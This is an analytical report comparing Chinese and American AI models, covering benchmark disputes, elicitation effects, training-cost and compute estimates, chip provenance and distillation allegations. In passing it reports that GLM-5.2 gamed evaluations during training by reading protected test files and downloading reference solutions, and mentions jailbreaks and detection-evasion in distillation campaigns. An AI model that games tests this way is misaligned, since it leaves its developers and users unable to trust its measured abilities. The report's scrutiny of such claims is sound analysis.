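Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability in June as "roughly positioned between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8". According to *Z.ai pitches GLM-5.2 for long-running software engineering tasks* (2026), Z.ai put the model 1 percent behind Opus 4.8 and 1 percent ahead of GPT-5.5 on FrontierSWE, a test of long programming projects. Z.ai also reported a score of 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 85.0 for Opus 4.8.

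CAISI quoted the claim and responded with results from PortBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 19 points below Opus 4.8, far below the older Opus 4.6, and no better than V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 also trailed Opus 4.8 on the public SWE-bench Verified, by 75.3 percent to 87.1 percent, so contamination isn't needed to explain the disagreement.

Some independent results support Z.ai's claim. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 came third, behind Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, on an Artificial Analysis test in which models produce spreadsheets, presentations and memos. *New Chinese Open-Weight AI Model On Par With Mythos* (Asokan, 2026) reports that it came second, behind Fable 5, on a crowd-sourced ranking of web development. But making a web page that people like is a different task from rewriting a program exactly enough to pass hidden checks. Z.ai's claim seems fair for some kinds of coding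 but wrong about coding in general.

Models can also inflate their scores by cheating during a test. Z.ai disclosed that GLM-5.2 did this more than its predecessor. During training, the model read protected evaluation files and downloaded reference solutions, and Z.ai built a guard to stop it. The security company Semgrep relays this in *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) and calls the disclosure honest. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this kind of cheating if the model can access the answers.

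### How testers can understate a model

To find out the most a model can do, a tester has to supply suitable prompts, tools, settings and computing budget. This is called elicitation, and doing it badly usually makes the model look weaker than it is.

Differences in prompt wording alone can produce different results. For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a format that Z.ai recommends, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. GLM-5.2 beat Opus 4.8 on two of the three tests with this format, but its scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. At those lower scores, it would have lost all three tests if Opus 4.8's scores had stayed the same.

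Another source of error is quantization, which means storing each weight at lower precision to save memory and speed up the model. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, gives the full download as 1.51 terabytes for 753 billion weights, or 16 bits per weight. CAISI ran an 8-bit version, half that size, because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its users. To make sure the lower precision didn't hurt performance much, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA Diamond and the AIME 2026 mathematics test. Some home users compress the model to two bits per weight, and their disappointment with it may not reflect the quality of the original.

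Testers also limit how many tokens (fragments of text) a model can read and write on a task, so a wordy model reaches the limit sooner than a terse one of equal ability. CAISI counts every token written in full, every new token read at 23 percent, and all tokens read, including rereading, at 2 percent. A model that writes 200,000 tokens, reads 500,000 new ones and, by rereading its notes at each step, reads 10 million in total has used 200,000 + 115,000 + 200,000 = 515,000 weighted tokens. CAISI would stop it on SWE-bench Verified, where the limit is 500,000, but not on PortBench, where the limit is a million.

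The software that turns a model into an agent can affect scores more than any of this. It controls which files the model sees, runs the model's commands and returns the results. When Semgrep tested models on finding a type of security flaw, GPT-5.5 scored 61 percent in Semgrep's own system and 20 percent in a general coding agent. Opus 4.8 scored 53 and 28 percent. CAISI used the same basic agent for nearly all its agent tests, which is fair in one sense, but a developer's score may come from software built to suit its own model. CAISI says its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers' and suspects that the prompt, agent software and token limit are the reasons.

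Finally, using outside hosts, as UK AISI did and CAISI avoided doing, can affect the result. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the security company A Security had to change hosts while testing a DeepSeek model because the first host had often fallen back to a substitute.

UK AISI says its setup "likely slightly underestimates" what open-weight models can do, because the testers didn't look for the prompts and settings that suit each model best. When V4 Pro refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), they tried again until it agreed. They also repeated the comparison with more tasks and a budget of 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million per attempt, and the same American models remained the closest match. Better prompts and settings might therefore shorten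 the measured lag a little, but a larger token budget alone probably wouldn't.

### The case against CAISI's method

Outsiders have to take much of CAISI's work on trust. Only CAISI can run PortBench, which produced one of the largest gaps for V4 Pro, and CAISI relied mainly on it when answering Z.ai. In May, CAISI said it would publish a detailed description of the test later. Without seeing the tasks, outsiders can't check whether the tasks happen to suit American models or whether the agent software held the Chinese models back. CAISI is also part of a government that wants American companies to win. The headline announcing its first DeepSeek evaluation, in 2025, said that it "Finds Shortcomings and Risks" in DeepSeek's models.

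CAISI also changes which tests it uses. By July it had added ExploitBench, on which American models have a large lead, and dropped ARC-AGI-2. Because CAISI turns off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, someone who tests the public versions on hacking may find a smaller gap between American and Chinese models.

Public rankings have shown smaller gaps. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro passed GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. A sceptic could reasonably ask why the gap looks so wide on a test only the American government can run.

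The best reply is that other organizations' tests show wide gaps too. The ARC Prize Foundation, which isn't part of the government, makes the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, on which V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points, nearly the same gap as on PortBench. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench and made it public, so anyone with the hardware can repeat CAISI's comparison. Irregular, a security testing company, reports in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that GLM-5.2 solved none of the challenges in the company's suite of multi-step attacks. The model often finished the reconnaissance or an early stage but got no further, much as UK AISI saw on its simulated company network.

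CAISI has also published results favourable to Chinese developers. For example, it found V4 Pro cheaper to use than a comparable American model on most tests. It is also unclear which result the American government would prefer. In a joint report of 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) listed "near-frontier performance" among the reasons American businesses adopt Chinese models. The committee wants the government to act, and evidence that Chinese models are nearly as good supports its case.

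Public rankings also depend on choices about method. Tom's Hardware reported that when Artificial Analysis changed its method in the autumn, Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the tests it added, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. The advantage of a public ranking is that outsiders can see and debate such changes.

American models don't always do better on new questions. A Security built web applications with planted flaws for a test it published on 23 November, so no model could have trained on them. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash found 93 percent of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86 percent, and it was the only model to find every flaw at least once in three runs. The best American model tested, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, also found 86 percent per run. With 14 flaws in each application, the difference between 93 and 86 percent is one flaw. A Security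 didn't test any Anthropic models, and its system gave every model the same 100 leads to follow up. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that Chinese models do well only on questions they have seen before.

The exact size of the lag depends on CAISI's choices, as critics say. But those choices can't account for all of it, because a lag also appears on public tests and in results from testers outside the US government. CAISI could resolve much of the remaining doubt by letting an outside group run PortBench, or by publishing old tasks as it replaces them.

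### How "matches Mythos" became a headline

On 26 June 2026, the Wall Street Journal ran the headline "China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race". The Chinese model was GLM-5.2, and the American one was Mythos, which Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking ability. The article, excerpted at length in Slashdot's *China's AI Matches Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Causing Worry Over US Restrictions*, opened with the more cautious claim of a match "in some cybersecurity scenarios" and said that GLM-5.2 still lagged behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's products in other tasks. It cited tests by Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 came out ahead of Opus 4.8. For the comparison with Mythos, it cited researchers who said that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 could both match Mythos's bug-finding "when given further instructions".

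Semgrep had published its test four days earlier. The test didn't include Mythos, whose name appears in the title as a joke about cheap substitutes. Semgrep asked models to find one type of flaw, the insecure direct object reference, in real open-source web applications. A website with this flaw shows a record to anyone who requests it by number, without checking whether they're allowed to see it. A customer can then read someone else's data by changing the number in the web address.

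Semgrep scored the models with F1, a measure that combines the share of real flaws a model finds (recall) with the share of its reports that are correct (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent. A model would get that score if it found 39 percent of the flaws and 61 percent of its reports were false alarms. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, scored 37 percent with Opus 4.6 and 28 percent with newer versions.

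These scores don't rank the models, because the software differed as well. GLM-5.2 ran in a minimal agent and Claude in Anthropic's own. Opus 4.6 scored higher than its successors, and MiniMax M3 scored 23 percent to GPT-5.5's 20, yet GPT-5.5 got the highest score of all when it ran inside Semgrep's system. Semgrep wasn't sure which agent had produced GPT-5.5's lower score. Its table lists OpenAI's Codex, with a note that a colleague "assumes, does not know". Semgrep called the result "one task, one dataset, one run" and warned that it wasn't a like-for-like comparison.

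These qualifications soon disappeared. By 29 June, Asokan's headline described GLM-5.2 as "On Par With Mythos". On 1 July, Sivesind (2026) published "China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding" in *Alert*, citing Semgrep and the Journal as if they had reached this finding independently, although the Journal had relied partly on Semgrep. AInauten News' *China's Z.ai claims it can match Mythos on cybersecurity* (2026) attributed the claim to Z.ai, which, according to CAISI, had published no hacking scores for the model. Another Chinese company, 360 Security Technology, had just called its own bug-finding tool comparable to Mythos, which may have added to the confusion.

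By contrast, eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) concluded that the evidence supported only a narrow claim about assisted security analysis. It also cited a separate test by the company Graphistry, in which GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges and tied some closed models. Claude Opus, running in Graphistry's own software, solved 35.

Before GLM-5.2, the security company AISLE had already argued in a paper that cheaper models can find the same bugs as Mythos. A penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems) reviews that paper in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*. The blogger thezvi, in *WSJ Article Claiming China Has Matched Anthropic Is Obvious Nonsense*, replies that many models can recognise a flaw once someone points them to the right stretch of code. He argues that Mythos differs because it finds flaws on its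 own, at scale, and combines them into working attacks. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, similarly reports that Mythos Preview writes code to trigger a suspected bug, runs it, reads the error when it fails and tries again until it has proof.

NIST (2026) released CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, three weeks after the Journal's headline. ExploitBench measures how many of up to 16 milestones a model reaches for each of 41 flaws, from crashing the program to taking control of it. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent and Mythos Preview 57.2 percent. Opus 4.8, which the Journal's researchers had also credited with matching Mythos, scored 38.1 percent. On the hacking puzzles of CTF-Archive-Diamond, GLM-5.2 scored 39.3 percent and Mythos Preview 65.6 percent.

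The July joint test by UK AISI and CAISI gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24 percent on ExploitBench, 2.6 points higher than CAISI's own test. Neither publication explains the difference. CAISI rebuilt the benchmark in its own testing software and allowed 300 messages per task, so different settings in the joint test could explain the difference. Chance might account for some of it too, since CAISI reports a margin of 0.9 for its own figure. On either score, GLM-5.2 is more than 30 points behind Mythos Preview.

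These results refute the headline, but they don't settle the narrower claim about finding bugs. In ExploitBench, the model starts from a known flaw, while in Semgrep's test it has to find one. GLM-5.2 may well be as good as Mythos at spotting some kinds of flaw when told what to look for. To find out, a tester would have to run both models on the same code with the same software, and neither Semgrep nor CAISI did that.

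Developers have since begun to publish hacking scores themselves. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it published results on two hacking tests, ExploitBench and CyberGym, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Governments also run ExploitBench, so Z.ai's claims are easier to check. The comparison with Mythos came up again in November, when Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* put Kimi K3.1 Pro only a few points below Mythos 5 on a key benchmark. Whether that result means more than the June headline depends on what tasks the benchmark contains and whether the same tester ran both models with the same tools.

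## Can claims about training cost, chips and copying be checked?

Outsiders can roughly check a developer's stated cost for a training run, because the size of the model and the amount of training text largely determine how much computation the run needed. They can't tell from the weights which chips the developer used or how much of the text came from a competitor's model. Companies and governments hold the evidence on both questions, and the accusers have published little of it.

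### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered

The best-known cost claim is DeepSeek's. In December 2024, its technical report for V3, the model from which it later built R1, put the cost of training at about $5.6 million. DeepSeek counted GPU-hours (one GPU, or AI chip, running for one hour) and multiplied them by an assumed rental price:

2.788 million GPU-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

In September 2025, DeepSeek's R1 paper in *Nature* gave a cost of $294,000, based on 147,000 GPU-hours at the same $2 per GPU-hour. That covered only turning V3 into a reasoning model. Training V3 from scratch and then turning it into R1 would have cost about $5.9 million.

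DeepSeek disclosed in its V3 report that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries, data and the purchase of the hardware. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips. If each chip cost $30,000 including its share of the server (a round number for illustration), the cluster cost over $60 million, eleven times the price of the run. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

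Both figures can be right. The smaller is roughly what another company would pay to repeat the final training run if it already knew exactly what to do, and the larger is closer to the cost of working that out. Much of the alarm in January 2025 came from comparing the cost of DeepSeek's final run with the entire budgets of American companies, which also include failed experiments, salaries and data centres.

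### Estimating the computing from outside

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb is

compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, the program multiplies every parameter by a number and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations. It then works backwards through the network to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. For a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the active parameters.

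This rule can be used to check the GPU-hours DeepSeek reports for V3. The model has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek reports 14.8 trillion training tokens, so the main run needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek says this run took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or 9.6 billion GPU-seconds, so each chip averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The chip's theoretical maximum is just under 10¹⁵ in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in the 8-bit arithmetic DeepSeek used for much of the work. Large training runs often reach about a third of the 16-bit maximum, so the claimed hours are plausible. If DeepSeek had claimed 250,000 GPU-hours, the chips would have had to run faster than they physically can.

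The same calculation works for V4 Pro, from April 2026. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* (2026) lists 49 billion active parameters, and LabIndex's *DeepSeek V4* lists 33 trillion training tokens:

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about three times the compute used for V3 or for Moonshot's Kimi K2. *Kimi K2* (2025), the model's technical report, lists 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens. At V3's speed per chip, training V4 Pro would have taken about 7.9 million GPU-hours, or about $16 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

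An outsider can confirm the 49 billion figure by inspecting the weights, but has to rely on DeepSeek for the number of training tokens. Kili Technology, which sells training-data services, gives "32T+" for the V4 release, a difference of only 3 percent. If the true token count were twice as high, the training compute would double too.

The result is also a minimum, because the rule leaves out the extra computation for very long texts and covers only the main training run. According to Kili, DeepSeek then trained specialist models separately and distilled ten of these into one model.

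This method can't check some efficiency claims, such as Moonshot's "250 percent" for Kimi K3, because the rule counts operations, not how much a model learns from them. Testing that claim would require training two models on the same data, one with the old design and one with the new. Small versions might be affordable, but the results might not hold at K3's size.

By 2026, a final run costing a few million dollars was not extraordinary for a model the size of V3. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean government-backed model of similar size, with 33 billion active parameters. Its developers planned the main run around 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips for about 70 days, or 860,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed $4 an hour for each of these newer chips, the run would cost about $3.4 million.

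### Which chips trained the 2026 models?

DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a chip slowed down to meet American export rules, which Nvidia could sell in China until October 2023. DeepSeek's technical report for V4 doesn't name the training chips. Chris McGuire notes this omission in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), and also reports that American officials assert DeepSeek used smuggled Blackwells, a newer Nvidia generation that is banned in China. The omission is consistent with that assertion, but also with DeepSeek having used Huawei chips and found them slow, or simply not wanting to tell American regulators what it owned.

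In December 2025, the news site The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips. Nvidia said it had seen no substantiation and called the alleged scheme far-fetched. Nvidia also has a stake in the matter, since proof of large-scale smuggling would invite tighter controls on its sales.

Huawei's role is just as hard to establish. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek launches 1.6 trillion parameter V4 on Huawei chips* calls V4 the first major frontier release optimised for Huawei's Ascend processors instead of Nvidia's. But McGuire says DeepSeek optimised it for inference, which means running a finished model. A model can run on one company's chips after being trained on another's. Huawei also says that its Ascend A3 system, designed for very large training runs, now supports V4, according to EqualOcean's *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced*. That would let someone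 train V4 on Huawei hardware, but it doesn't mean DeepSeek did. Quartz (2026) reports that Huawei says its processors played some role, and that the split between Huawei and Nvidia chips in training is unknown. Headlines describing MiniMax's M4 as "built for Huawei chips" also don't establish which chips MiniMax used to train it.

The allegation about Kimi K3 is more specific. On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had also used GB300 systems in Thailand, probably for training. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* reports this and says Moonshot had not responded. The export ban forbids bringing restricted chips into China, but renting time on chips that stay in another country may be legal.

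The compute estimate rules out the popular inference that a model as good as V4 must have needed smuggled chips, though it can't settle any of these claims. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s could have supplied 7.9 million GPU-hours in about 160 days if it ran as efficiently as it did for V3, and DeepSeek had sixteen months between the two models. But DeepSeek also needed chips for experiments and for customers, and McGuire notes that it admits it lacks the chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers.

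Investigators can't tell from the weights which chips were used in training, because a number is the same whichever chip calculated it. A file stored in a format that suits Blackwell chips would be only a hint, since developers can convert weights after training. Training logs would be better evidence, because they normally record the type and speed of the hardware, which would be enough to tell Nvidia chips from Huawei ones. To tell legally bought chips from smuggled ones, investigators would need invoices, customs records and serial numbers. For the Thai systems, the data centre's operator should know who rented which machines and when. The American government may have some of these records, but Kratsios didn't publish any with his post.

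### The distillation allegations of February 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House committee on competition with China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and of using "new, obfuscated methods" to get around OpenAI's defences (Taipei Times, 2026, carrying Bloomberg's report). *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, published by The News International and based on Reuters, reports OpenAI's claim that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. OpenAI also said the employees had written code to automatically collect outputs for distillation. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond. The passages quoted in these reports describe methods but give no quantities.

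In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published eleven days later, Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | How Anthropic says it identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|
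| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe rewordings of sensitive questions | Shared payment methods, synchronised traffic, metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched MiniMax's product plans |

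Some of the prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which would give DeepSeek worked examples for training its own model to reason. Others asked Claude to grade answers, and a developer can use those grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever a model did to earn a high score. Anthropic also says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

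Account records are the best evidence for the narrow claim that a company's staff queried Claude on a large scale. A payment card or an internal address can identify a customer far more reliably than anything in a model's writing. But Anthropic published only a description of its records, so an outsider can't test the attribution. The missing records matter more because accounts didn't each belong to a single customer. Anthropic says the Chinese companies bought access from resellers, and that one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. The count of exchanges therefore depends on how well Anthropic separated the distillation traffic from the other requests. Anthropic also says that industry partners saw the same actors in some cases, which would help if the partners published their findings.

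Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion. It argues in its post that distillation makes Chinese progress look more independent than it is and strengthens the case for chip controls, which Anthropic has long supported. But Google and xAI have made the same accusation against Chinese companies as Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Mahmood's (2026) written testimony to the House committee.

In the same Council on Foreign Relations piece, Michael Horowitz misreports Anthropic's numbers. He attributes all of the accounts and all 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, but Anthropic attributed about 1 percent of the exchanges to it.

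### The White House's accusations

On 23 April 2026, the day before DeepSeek released V4, Kratsios signed a memorandum titled *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models*. In it, he says the government has information that foreign entities "principally based in China" are running "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models (PBS News, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, 2026). According to the memorandum, as quoted by Asia Times, the campaigns use tens of thousands of proxy accounts, along with jailbreaks that expose proprietary information. Because the memorandum names no company (Defense One, 2026), its claims are hard to confirm or rebut.

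The memorandum concedes that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", but says they let foreign companies release products that look comparable on some tests at much lower cost.

The concession matters for the accusation Kratsios made three months later, when he named a company for the first time. In a July post on X, he said the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" while developing K3. He added that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between several ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. Fable 5 was Anthropic's most powerful generally available model at the time. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3.

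Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, jokingly replied the next day that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). NDTV also quotes a pseudonymous commentator who claimed, without giving a source, that Moonshot was already testing K3 internally in April or May.

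Xian's argument is weaker than it looks. Fable 5 was already on a public ranking that Asokan described on 29 June, so at least some people had access before July. More importantly, a developer can distil another model without training a new one from scratch, by adding the copied answers in the last stage of training. That stage took only 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours, though newer models probably use far more. Still, a few weeks is little time to collect and use millions of answers, so the dates do count against the idea that most of K3's ability comes from Fable. They don't count against copying from older Claude models, which Moonshot had been querying long before, if Anthropic's February account is right.

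Other replies dispute the word "stealing" more than the facts. Several experts quoted by Shen called the accusations "political" or "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Beijing had earlier called similar complaints by American companies "groundless", according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai sees the American campaign as a sign of unease about China's open-source models. That may well be true, but an accusation made for political reasons can still be correct.

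DeepSeek has given a more substantive answer about its older models. In material published with the *Nature* paper, it said that V3's training text came from web pages, that some of these pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that it had not included those answers deliberately. If so, V3 learned from OpenAI's models indirectly, as any model trained on the recent web does.

### When a model calls itself Claude

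Soon after K3's launch, users shared a screenshot in which it introduced itself as Claude. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that K3, given no instructions, called itself Claude in 4 of 10 runs on 17 July. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 17 to 69 percent. When the researchers repeated the test three days later, K3 did not call itself Claude in any of 40 runs, probably because Moonshot had changed something on its servers.

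Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a larger test, which the same post summarises. K3 identified itself as Claude, while comparison models from Alibaba and OpenAI never did in 48 attempts each, but most of K3's claims came in response to one particular wording of the question. When Greenblatt wrote the start of K3's answer, K3 also produced exact version labels such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101". Real Claude models don't use these labels for themselves, so K3 must have learned them from text surrounding Claude's answers. That text could be Moonshot's own records of its queries or public code, where programmers routinely write such labels. The label quoted in the post also belongs to a model from November 2025, not to Fable.

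*Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* shows that a small amount of copying can produce this confusion. The researchers collected Claude Sonnet 4's answers to 1,000 everyday questions, removed every example that mentioned an AI model or company, and fine-tuned other models on the rest. They asked each model 22 questions about its identity, eight times each. OLMo-3-32B, an American open model, called itself Claude 52.8 percent of the time, compared with 2.8 percent after the same training on answers written by humans.

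The researchers think the model had already been trained on web text that showed Claude's writing next to Claude's name, so learning to write in that style led it to identify itself as Claude. To test this, they had another model rewrite the answers in crude "caveman" English and repeated the training on three models. The effect almost disappeared in two of them, but nearly half of it remained in DeepSeek-V3.1. The researchers ran each version of the experiment only once, so small differences between models mean little.

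Training on a thousand answers to everyday questions can't make a weak model strong, but it was enough to change the name the model gave. A model that calls itself Claude may therefore have trained on millions of Claude's answers, on a few hundred, or on web pages that contain them. A developer that copied on a large scale can also train the model to stop using the name, or replace the name in the data before training. American models misidentify themselves too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes says it is DeepSeek when asked in Chinese, and few people take that as proof that Anthropic copied DeepSeek.

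### Similar writing and similar weaknesses

Another approach is to compare how the models write. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* tested models in scenarios that tempted them to lie. Sonnet 4.6 introduced its honest answers with phrases such as "I want to be direct with you" in 88 percent of responses, K3 in 11 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in none. K3 used em dashes in 95 percent of its responses, GPT-5.2 in 92 percent and Sonnet in none. Greenblatt found that K3 talks about its values much as Claude does, but its hidden reasoning looks more like that of OpenAI's models.

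K3 isn't a simple copy of Claude by these measures, but the researchers chose the phrases by hand, call the analysis exploratory, and compared K3 with Sonnet 4.6, not Fable. Style is also a poor guide to ability. Moonshot could have trained K3 on Claude's answers to programming problems and then trained it to write differently, or K3 could have picked up Claude's phrases from the web and learned programming without Claude's answers.

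The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* looks at K3's weaknesses instead. K3 did well on general tests but never achieved code execution in ExploitBench. The article argues that a model trained on Claude's answers would lack this skill because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. K3's results fit that argument but could have other explanations. Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking, and Chinese models have tended to fall behind on long, difficult tasks that no filter blocks, such as those in PortBench. GLM-5.2 achieved no code execution either, although CAISI found it closer to the American models in hacking than overall.

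### Measuring how much came from copying

Even complete account records wouldn't show how much a model gained. Suppose the average answer in Anthropic's count was 2,000 tokens. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would then come to 300 million tokens, or about 0.001 percent of V4 Pro's training text. That small share could still matter, because worked solutions to hard problems can teach a model far more per token than ordinary web pages, and grades from a strong model can guide training without adding any text. But some of the exchanges may have been used only in failed experiments or in other work that never reached a released model.

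McGuire writes that distillation saves DeepSeek "hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars" in research costs, but he shows no calculation. A real figure would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied answers, and comparing the results. Only the developer has the data for that. An outsider could run a rougher test by fine-tuning an open model on a known number of Claude's answers and measuring how much its scores rise. That would at least show how much 150,000 or 3.4 million exchanges can improve a model.

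To find out whether the answers were used in training at all, an independent auditor could search Moonshot's training data for the responses in Anthropic's logs. The auditor would need access to both.

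## Will the gap close?

How long the American lead lasts also depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American chips and models. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. If a chip shortage causes the lag, it should last as long as the shortage, but if the lag is mostly the time it takes to copy an American model, it should persist even if China gets more chips. Some people think Chinese developers are already catching up and the lag will soon disappear.

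### Does computing power protect the American lead?

In the Council on Foreign Relations piece on DeepSeek V4, Chris McGuire says chip controls helped create a seven-month American lead. He wrote in April that the gap might already be widening, because American companies use AI to speed up work on their next models. He argues that the US could open a lead "measured in years, not months" if it closed the loopholes in its controls on chips, models and chipmaking tools.

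Much of the advantage of having more chips comes before the final training run. AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), so a company with more chips can test more ideas and see which ones work at large scale. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. According to the article, the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. It also quotes Tang Jie of Z.ai, who said the gap may actually be widening, even though saying so doesn't help his company sell models.

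Extra computing power brings diminishing returns, though. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times the computing power of the Chinese ones and that this alone should give them a 13-month lead, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. Sixteen is four doublings, so if every doubling counts equally, each adds a little over three months. At that rate, a two-year lead would require about 170 times China's computing power, even if Chinese developers copied nothing. Tighter chip controls alone probably wouldn't produce McGuire's lead of years. AI systems that speed up research might, if American companies were the only ones with enough chips to run them in large numbers.

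The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in 2025 that a lack of chips would keep China three to six months behind through 2028. Most measurements since then fall within that range or slightly above it. The group also assumed that China would start pooling its computing power in a single national project in 2026, but the leading Chinese models still come from rival companies.

If chips are decisive, the lag should grow when chips become scarcer in China. The US Department of Commerce recently tightened its rules on renting chips in Asian data centres to Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai delayed its releases as a result, and says Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. But the nine-month figure is a projection, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.4 the same week.

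### Does copying keep China close?

ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who keeps up with less effort by riding close behind the leader. They can do this through distillation, by using techniques that American labs have already proven, or by waiting a few months and buying the same training data for much less. This also happens outside the US-China rivalry. *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

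IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 months of the 13-month lag that China's lack of computing power should cause. That would leave a lag close to the observed one, but IFP had little evidence, some of it from DeepSeek's experiments in training smaller models on R1's answers. Epoch AI looked at the same experiments and found that distillation reduced the computing needed several-fold on a science test, but by a factor of a hundred or more on a mathematics test. It guesses that distillation makes up for much, but not all, of a tenfold disadvantage in computing.

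The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a regular cycle of copying explains such a consistent lag better than independent innovation does. The consistency is weak evidence of copying, because two groups that improve independently at the same pace also stay the same distance apart. Epoch thinks the gap has held steady because the ratio of American to Chinese computing power probably hasn't changed much. The lag also hasn't been especially consistent, ranging from four to 14 months.

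Seeing what happens when copying gets harder would be more informative. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect users collecting it. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says its testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 percent of attempts and now succeed in under 1 percent. If copying has kept Chinese models close to American ones, Chinese models trained after these changes should fall further behind. They should lose less ground in agentic coding, because customers can still see which files the American model edits and which commands it runs.

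But the new defences arrived at about the same time as the limits on renting chips, so if the lag grows in 2027, either could be the cause. Comparing companies might help show which. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei chips, so the rental limits should hurt it less than they hurt Z.ai, while hidden reasoning makes copying harder for both.

### Could China catch up?

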